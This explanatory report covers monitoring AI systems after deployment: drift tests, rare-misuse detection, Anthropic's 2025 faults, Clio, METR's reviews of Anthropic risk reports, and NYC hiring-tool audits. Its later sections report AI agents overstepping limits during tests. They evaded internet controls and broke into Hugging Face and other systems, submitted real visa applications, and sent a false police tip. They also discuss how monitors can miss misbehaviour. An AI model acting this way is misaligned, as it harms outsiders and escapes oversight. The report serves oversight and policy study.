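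That result doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the triage model is equally accurate for young and old patients, its accuracy stays the same when the population is older. Large samples make harmless alarms more likely. With 100,000 patients in each group, the limit falls to 0.6 percentage points, so the test would report drift if the share of patients aged 50 or younger fell from 40% to 39%.

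A model's predictions can get worse without any drift in its inputs. After the new guideline for heart patients, for example, ages and vital signs would look the same as before, so the test would find nothing. A test that checks one input at a time can also miss a change in how inputs combine, for instance if the hospital saw as many fevers as before but in old patients instead of young ones. Tests such as maximum mean discrepancy compare many inputs at once, but their results depend on how the analyst defines similarity between patients.

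### Monitoring with few correct answers

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals test separately for drift and harm. It cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release, and it describes existing monitoring as largely manual and sporadic.

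In their scheme, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a preset margin, chosen according to what would matter to patients. The margin keeps a trivial decline from triggering an alarm just because the sample is large. The hospital can compare performance with the model's earlier results or with a fixed minimum, such as the triage hospital's requirement to flag 90% of intensive-care patients.

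Comparing new results with earlier ones takes more data because the earlier figure is itself an estimate. The insurer needed 1,400 rechecks to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, assuming the original 2% was exact. If the 2% came from a sample of the same size as the new one, each sample would need about 3,000 decisions.

Testing the data first saves work because a test for input drift needs no correct answers. But a hospital that tested only the inputs would never reach the second stage if the relation between inputs and outcomes changed without any drift in the inputs. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, which needs correct answers, so their scheme requires fewer of them but still requires some.

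A hospital with few recorded outcomes can use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The bank in the credit example did this when it counted borrowers who fell behind in their first four months. Substitutes can be misleading from the start, as the billing codes that Epic used to identify sepsis were, or become inaccurate over time.

The other way is to choose which cases to check. If experts examine the patients with the least certain predictions, they will usually find more errors per hour than in a random sample. These patients are not typical, so the analyst can't treat their error rate as the model's overall rate. Dolin and colleagues cite work on selection methods that keep the statistical test valid.

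They also propose a test for whether errors have shifted from some patients to others. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1.8% for nine-tenths of patients and rises from 2% to 3.8% for the rest. The average is still 2%, so a test of the average would miss the change. A test that analyzes errors together with patients' characteristics could detect it, although it needs enough correct answers for the smaller group.

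Dolin and colleagues object to letting the model keep learning from new data so that it adapts before anyone has to raise an alarm. They argue that this also needs a frequent supply of correct answers, can make the model follow random fluctuations, and leaves regulators with a system that changes too often to examine.

Their proposal covers models that predict a definite outcome, not language models. It also assumes that cases within each period are independent, which is not true of patients in a flu outbreak. Few studies focus on the shortage of correct answers to check predictions against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that only 3.3% of studies explicitly aimed to monitor models with few or no correct answers.

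### Searching for rare misuse

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 conversations with a chat assistant is seriously harmful. A detector flags 99% of the harmful conversations and only 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful. The detector flags 99 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so a flag is right about 1% of the time:

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.98%

At two minutes a flag, reviewers would need almost 340 hours to find the 99 cases. A more sensitive detector could catch only one more harmful conversation. The operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, for half of the flags to be right.

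A second detector could filter out many of the false flags. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 98 harmful conversations and about 10 harmless ones, so a shared flag would be right 91% of the time. In practice, the two would probably share many mistakes. For example, both might well flag a crime novelist's question about poisons.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether misuse is growing. If harmful conversations doubled, the total would rise from about 10,100 to 10,200, but a total that size varies by about 100 by chance. Reading conversations at random is no better, because a reviewer who read 10,000 would have a 90% chance of finding nothing harmful. If they found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 30 in 100,000 by the 3/n bound.

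These figures apply only if the detector recognises the kind of misuse in question. For a new kind, the detection rate could be close to zero instead of 99%, and the operator would have no flags to show that anything was wrong.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Ordinary faults can also be hard to find in a language model, even when they affect many people. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three errors in the company's computing systems that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

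The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

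The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The third arose when a change to how Claude selects each word or part of a word exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates the program for the chips. The error sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the cause was fixed.

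Anthropic had been using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations, whose results vary a lot by chance.

By a rough calculation, the first fault would have had little effect on a test score in mid-August. Suppose Anthropic had put 1,000 fresh questions through the live service then, and that Claude normally answered 80% of them correctly. About eight questions would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight, it would have lost about six correct answers, less than the 13 or so by which such a score varies by chance. At the 16% misrouting rate of 31 August, 160 questions would have reached the wrong servers, and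 a serious loss of quality on those would have been easy to see.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Users' reports filled part of this gap. The first reports, in early August, looked like the usual mix of complaints, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not at first connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Reports that described a specific change or included an example did help isolate the causes, and complaints about an older model, Opus 3, led Anthropic to reverse the third fault in that model too. Anthropic's status page, *Model output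 quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a check for unexpected characters before each release. It said it would run the evaluations continuously on the live service. This would help most with faults like the misrouted requests, which a test outside the live service cannot reproduce. Anthropic also planned tools for investigating users' reports without exposing their conversations.

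### Analysing use without reading conversations

Developers have also built tools that summarise what people do with a chat assistant, so that nobody has to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the one that Anthropic had developed. It works in stages:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
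2. The program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar meanings.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or users.
4. A language model gives each remaining group a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another check removes any description that still contains private information, and the program arranges the rest from broad topics to narrow ones.

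In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio's main advantage is that analysts don't have to know what they are looking for. It revealed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that judged each one separately would have flagged nothing. For safety work of this kind, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

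Clio also helped Anthropic check its misuse detectors. They had been flagging requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The check relied on another language model to judge which conversations were concerning, so it could show where that model and the detectors disagreed but not prove which was right.

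According to Tamkin and colleagues, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also note that it cannot prove that a kind of behaviour is absent or show what people did after a conversation ended.

Usage analysis has since become more regular. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that it now samples conversations every day for its economic research, instead of using seven-day samples. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides updated figures on how people use ChatGPT through individual accounts.

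Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and begun to let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluator METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only the grouped results. A badly worded question can produce misleading groups, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. The researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude.

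For the same reason, the results are a poor measure of how common a harm is. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Claude also tends to describe minor faults in strong terms, and may call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how often something happens, and the open-ended groups to understand what it looks like.

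Clio's privacy protections are also in dispute. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the published results and failed. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that neither this audit nor Clio's layers of protection are enough to rule out leaks.

Google researchers Knop and Liu (2025) describe a stricter approach in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*. Their system mathematically guarantees differential privacy, which means roughly that the results would be almost the same if any one person's data were left out. The system can show what millions of people use a chatbot for, but it is unsuitable for finding one dangerous user because the same guarantee that protects users prevents the results from revealing what any one of them did.

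Some business customers don't allow the developer to keep their conversations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that the existing safeguards for these customers judge each request separately, which makes it easier to hide misuse by spreading it over several sessions. OpenAI's new system looks for misuse across related requests and returns only limited warnings, without showing staff the text. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's policy of keeping data for 30 days. OpenAI's approach protects confidentiality better, but if only 1% of warnings about a rare misuse are correct, someone has to read the text to tell which ones.

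### What the operator cannot see

All these methods need records, but a developer receives none from copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch it off. A company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but not people who run their own copies. One participant in NIST's workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Users can also retrain them for purposes that the developer forbids.

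A harm can also be too small to notice in any one conversation. Suppose a chat assistant advises people on what salary to ask for, and suggests 1% less to women than to equally qualified men. A woman who would otherwise have asked for $50,000 asks for $500 less. If 100,000 such women a year follow the advice and get what they ask for, they lose $50 million in total. None of them would know to complain, because the advice looks sensible and they never see what the assistant would have told a man. The operator may not find the difference either, especially if it doesn't record users' sex.

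Other effects happen outside the conversation. A chat assistant's logs may show that it drafted a complaint about a neighbour, but not whether the complaint was true or what happened to the neighbour, who may never have used the assistant. Anthropic began a survey in April 2026 partly because it lacked information about Claude's effects outside users' sessions. Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's answers to samples of their Claude use. The survey can show how these users think their work is changing, but it covers only people who use Claude fairly often, so it leaves out anyone affected only by other people's use of AI.

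### What an audit or a new evaluation could add

| What monitoring may miss | What a new evaluation could add | What an audit could add |
|---|---|---|
| A small rise in errors | A large batch of recent cases checked by experts | Whether the usual sample is big enough to detect a decline that matters |
| A changed relation between inputs and correct answers | Recent cases with up-to-date answers | Whether anyone checks that the old answers still hold |
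| Rare misuse | Planted examples that show what the detector misses | Whether staff handle flags properly |
| A fault that affects few requests | Repeated tests on every type of live server | A comparison of complaints with the record of technical changes |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Tests before release, including with the safeguards removed | Very little once other people run the model |
| A harm spread thinly over many people | Matched requests that differ in one detail | Whether the operator has looked for such harms |
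| Effects outside the logs | Very little without a study of the people affected | Very little if the auditors see only the operator's records |

A new evaluation is most useful when testers can create the cases that monitoring lacks. In the salary example, testers could submit pairs of requests that are identical except for whether a man or a woman is asking, then compare the suggested salaries. This would reveal the 1% gap more clearly than reading any number of individual conversations. If the difference within a pair typically varied by 10% of salary for unrelated reasons, about 620 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with the same 5% limit on false alarms.

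Testers can check a misuse detector in a similar way, by planting 200 harmful conversations and counting how many it flags. If it flags 190, they know it catches roughly 95% of misuse of that kind. They still don't know how often real users attempt such misuse, or whether real attempts look like the planted ones.

Repeating an old evaluation helps much less. If the triage hospital reran its test on the 40,000 past visits after adopting the new guideline for heart patients, the unchanged model would again flag 92% of the intensive-care cases, because those outcomes were recorded under the old guideline.

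An audit adds most where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together. In Anthropic's case, an auditor with access to the complaints and the record of technical changes could have looked for a link between the two on 29 August, but only if an audit had been under way then. A later auditor could check Anthropic's statement that it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders cannot confirm from Claude's answers alone.

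Neither activity reveals much about effects outside the logs when it relies on the operator's data. To find those effects, Tamkin and colleagues recommend user surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world impact. At the triage hospital, for example, someone would have to phone the patients who gave up waiting and went home.

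## Whether organisations can be relied on to monitor themselves

The methods described so far work only if the operator wants to find its own faults and is willing to report them. Organisations often have reasons not to, which is the usual argument for an independent check. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models and exposed weaknesses that the public could not have seen. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since 2023, but researchers who looked for these audits found very few.

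### Reasons to under-report

Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops saw little incentive to report incidents. According to Rao and colleagues, participants also noted that some people benefit from withholding information that would help society but make themselves look bad. The literature reviewed alongside the workshops mentions trade secrets and competition for users' attention, as well as fear of legal claims, as reasons for not sharing information.

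Organisations that monitor best can lose business because they find and report more errors. Suppose two vendors sell triage models that each make a serious error in 1% of cases. One vendor checks 2,000 cases a month and reports 20 errors, while the other checks 100 cases and reports one. A hospital that compared only the number of reported errors would buy from the second vendor.

An organisation can also avoid finding problems by not looking for them. One participant pointed out that people can retrain a model to generate sexual abuse material and many organisations do not monitor for this. The participant who asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring also doubted audits, because both often take place in a "regulatory vacuum".

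When monitoring finds an incident, someone has to interpret it, and the company has a stake in the milder interpretation. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation and, in its own September assessment, judged the behaviour misaligned. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has accepted Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

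Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose their own monitoring failures. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the lapses Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 included a case in which AI agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. A company that had decided to hide its monitoring failures would be unlikely to publish such a case. But outsiders can't tell from the lapses a company discloses how many others it left out or never found.

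Public bodies have the same problem. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and it relies on the agencies to report them. A state audit covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) questioned that reliance. The city replied that agencies had reported a record number of tools for the March 2026 list. An auditor would still have to search the agencies' systems and contracts to find the missing ones.

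### What insiders do better

The main arguments for self-monitoring are speed, access and expertise. OpenAI recognised within three days that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, whereas an annual review might have been months away. Anthropic's engineers could trace some of Claude's bad answers to a compiler error because they knew how the company's servers worked. An outsider would have needed permission to inspect the system and weeks to learn it.

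Access matters most when there are very many records. Anthropic found the first three break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, one person working full time would have needed about 75 years to read them.

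However, the first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When it scanned the missing set, it found a fourth incident, from January.

In this case, an outside check helped before any outsider had read the records, because gathering them for someone else led Anthropic to discover that its own search was incomplete. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, it could have overlooked it in all 9.2 million transcripts. An outside team could test for this by planting examples among the transcripts, or by having people reread a random sample.

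### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, was low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely. It adds that if a misaligned model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it in most of the situations considered.

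Monitoring supports the last layer. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, including automated checks of records after the event and tests of how well those checks work.

METR published its review of this section on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The reviewers did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced for METR five days earlier. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion while Anthropic checked the text.

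METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. It called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

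Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed how much Anthropic's results proved, but did no monitoring of their own. How much the results prove depends on how often the monitoring would catch a real fault. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a serious fault, and monitoring raises no alarm for a year. The chance falls to about 1% if the monitoring would have caught such a fault nine times out of ten, but only to about 8% if it would have caught it one time in five. The logs look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how sensitive the monitoring is. METR (2026) had already raised doubts in March about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

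METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also gets weaker over time. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, each more capable model reduces that protection, and the company has to rely more on the monitoring that METR doubted. A reader who saw only that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low would have missed this.

If Anthropic's staff had left a failure out of the internal document, METR could not have found it there. METR had wider access for its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

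In November, METR published a much deeper examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to a private version of the August document and extensive internal data. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore have to take much more of this examination on trust than of the earlier, lighter review, which was published in full.

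The deeper access was still useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public and private versions of the August document also differed in tone. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

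Anthropic's public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has learned from outsiders. Outside testers found gaps in its internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI then widened its coverage.

### New York City's bias audits

METR's reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make an outside check compulsory. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit of each tool every year and publish a summary.

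The auditor calculates what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. If a tool shortlists 32% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found that 18 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell which explanation applies.

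Employers have a lot of discretion in that decision. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly claim an exemption if they ensure that human managers play the predominant role. There are also practical obstacles to auditing. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, which the auditor needs to calculate the ratios.

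An employer that has seen a bad ratio has another reason to decide it is exempt. Publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find violations, since people rejected by a tool may not know it exists, especially if the employer never posted the notice. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that concluded the department's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

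The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. The department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other failings, such as inconsistent complaint handling, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the bias audits that employers submitted or posted. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

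The 17 cases are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how common violations are across the city. But the gap between these 17 cases and the department's one suggests that its reviewers did not recognise some violations.

Even an employer that complies fully may miss a problem, because the yearly audit uses old data. Suppose 1,000 people a month apply to a company, half of them women. From January to September, its tool shortlists 32% of the men and 30% of the women. In October, the vendor updates the tool, and the women's rate falls to 22%.

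An audit of the whole year would find that the tool had shortlisted 28% of the women and 32% of the men, a ratio of 0.875. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this result would look acceptable. But the ratio for the last three months was 0.69. A monthly check would have revealed the problem in October, when the tool shortlisted 110 women and 160 men. If the update had changed nothing, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one month in 300.

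The yearly audit and the monthly check would both miss some problems. *Null Compliance* points out that the audits measure one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. A tool that rejected most applicants over 55, or most of those with a disability, could still have perfect ratios for race and gender.

### Access, standards, independence or enforcement?

People who want better audits disagree about what is wrong with the existing ones. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, blames lack of access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that outsiders who test only the finished model shortly before release will miss harm that arises earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and faults in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some of its agents. Apollo Research was itself preparing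 to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if companies agree. But METR's experience supports the argument, because the internal documents changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring.

METR's access to extensive internal data did not settle how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

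Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees this as a lack of standards. Auditors normally verify a definite claim, such as a company's stated profit. AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that others can work out the standards. Participants in NIST's workshops had reported the same lack of standards in monitoring.

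A lack of standards can't fully explain why audits fail, because New York City had a standard, the impact ratio, which is a simple calculation that any competent auditor can do. The city's audits failed mainly before and after the calculation, when employers decided whether the law applied to them and the department failed to check.

Independence is harder to judge from these cases. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review, and Gyges points out that METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. METR nevertheless published criticism of Anthropic, and Anthropic now expects its evaluators to own no shares in the companies they evaluate. However, METR has so far found the catastrophic risks it reviewed to be low. The arrangement will face a harder test when a reviewer concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company stands to lose billions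 by agreeing.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main weakness is enforcement for hiring tools, where the measure is known, and standards for the most capable general models, where poor access makes the problem worse. Lack of independence could be a serious problem in either field, but it does not explain the failures observed so far.

Monitoring data would help auditors most by improving their access to evidence. An auditor who received the monthly shortlisting figures could spot the October update without waiting for the yearly average. One with Anthropic's monitoring logs would not have to rely on a written summary. The auditor would need the underlying records as well as the totals, and would have to choose which records to examine.

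The data could also help to create standards, though more slowly. Nobody can set a sensible limit for a figure without knowing its normal range, which companies would gradually establish if they measured the figure in the same way. They would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which they cannot measure.

Monitoring data would not make oversight any more independent as long as the operator collects the data and decides what to pass on. The credit bank's figures were accurate, but the head of lending still closed the alerts.

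Enforcement would improve only if the authority received the data automatically and had the staff and the will to act on them. New York's department could then look for falling ratios instead of waiting for complaints. But it would first have to work out which employers the law covers, because monthly figures from the 18 employers that had posted audits would not cover the other 373.

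## When deployment begins

Most of the approaches described so far place tests before deployment, or release, and monitoring after it. The start of deployment is clear when a hospital switches on a triage model, but much less clear at an AI company whose agents use real computers during training, then work for the company's own staff, and later reach customers a few per cent at a time. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them.

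### Three starting points

For Rao and colleagues, the post-deployment period starts when a system enters "at least partial working operation" in production or application. Under EU law, most of a provider's monitoring duties start when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. AI companies use "deployment" in a third way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes "internal deployment", in which the company's own staff use a model for their work, from "external deployment", in which the company offers it to others.

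Suppose that a company develops an agent that writes software. The three definitions give different dates for its deployment.

| Month | Event | NIST | EU AI Act | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The company trains the agent on isolated computers | Not deployed | Not on the market | Research |
| March | It tests the agent on computers connected to the internet | Not deployed | Not on the market | Research |
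| April | Its engineers use the agent to write the company's software | Deployed | Probably neither on the market nor in service | Internal deployment |
| June | The first customers get the agent | Deployed | On the market | External deployment |

The agent could first harm an outsider in March, a month before the earliest of these starting points. From April it could also put a fault into software that the company's customers already use. Under the EU AI Act, a company can put a high-risk system into service by using it itself, but writing software is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. If the company kept the agent for its own engineers, it would never reach the June starting point.

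### Pilots, silent trials and staged release

Even a simple system can be partly deployed in a pilot, where an organisation uses it for real decisions on a small scale. If the triage hospital tried its model for four weeks on the night shift, when perhaps a fifth of its patients arrive, the model would score about 800 patients, of whom about 16 would need intensive care. Sixteen cases are too few to test the 90% requirement, because a model that caught only 80% of such cases would still have a one in seven chance of catching at least 15 of the 16. The hospital could learn much sooner whether nurses understand the scores.

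These measurements already count as monitoring under NIST's definition. However, a US federal agency might not have to make them, because small, temporary pilots can be exempt from OMB's minimum practices.

In a silent trial, like the one of a sepsis model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the model runs alongside existing practice. At the triage hospital, ten weeks would give about 200 intensive-care cases, and the model could not delay anyone's treatment because nobody would see its scores. Because the trial would use the live data feed, it could also reveal a fault like the misplaced breathing rates, which the test on old records could not. But it can't show how nurses would react to the scores, and the model may correctly flag a patient whom the nurses have overlooked without anyone knowing until afterwards.

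In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to more users if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chat assistant has a million conversations a day, and a new version fails badly in 1 of every 10,000. Releasing it to everyone would cause 100 failures a day, compared with about one if only 1% of users got it. If the company takes three days to recognise the problem and withdraw the version, the totals would be about 300 and three.

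The protection is weaker for rarer failures. If the new version fails once in a million conversations, a week at 1% has a 7% chance of including a failure, so the company will probably proceed to full release without seeing one. The company can also track the wrong metrics. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had positive results with real users, and Anthropic's trial releases to small groups missed the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

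Evaluation and monitoring are hard to separate during a staged release because they use the same data. When 1% of users have the new version, the company counts failures both to monitor how it is working for them and to evaluate whether everyone else should get it.

### Harm during tests in 2026

The triage hospital's first test used past patients' records, so it could not hurt anyone. Tests of AI agents are different because an agent's actions can have effects outside the test.

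In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so monitoring that started only at release would never have covered it.

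The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September also happened during security tests. In October the company disclosed further incidents that did not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In another test, in July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

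Research is in some ways riskier than ordinary use. 日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's reasons for controlling research more strictly. Models in research have not yet had the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run much larger groups of agents than customers do, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Models also take a huge number of actions during training that no one reviews individually.

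OpenAI had already recognised part of this problem in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first model to get that rating was Astra, on 1 September 2026, so the rule did not yet apply to any OpenAI model when the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The rule can't prevent harm during the tests that show a model to be dangerous, because it takes effect only after them.

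### The October 2026 key practices

The US government responded in October. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after its first formal meeting, NIST's CAISSI published guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices cover five stages:

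- To prepare, the organisation limits what its agents can access, tells them the bounds of the task and holds drills. It should expect agents to find and exploit faults in its security frequently.
- To detect incidents, it monitors for unexpected activity and checks that the monitoring works.
- To respond, it keeps and analyses the evidence and shuts down the unwanted activity.
- To recover, it strengthens the containment before it restarts the agents.
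- To report, it contacts the people affected, notifies the government and shares information with the public.

NIST already recommended much of this for after release, including monitoring plans, incident response and communication with affected people. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) points out that the new guidance applies it especially to models before deployment and to models with reduced safeguards.

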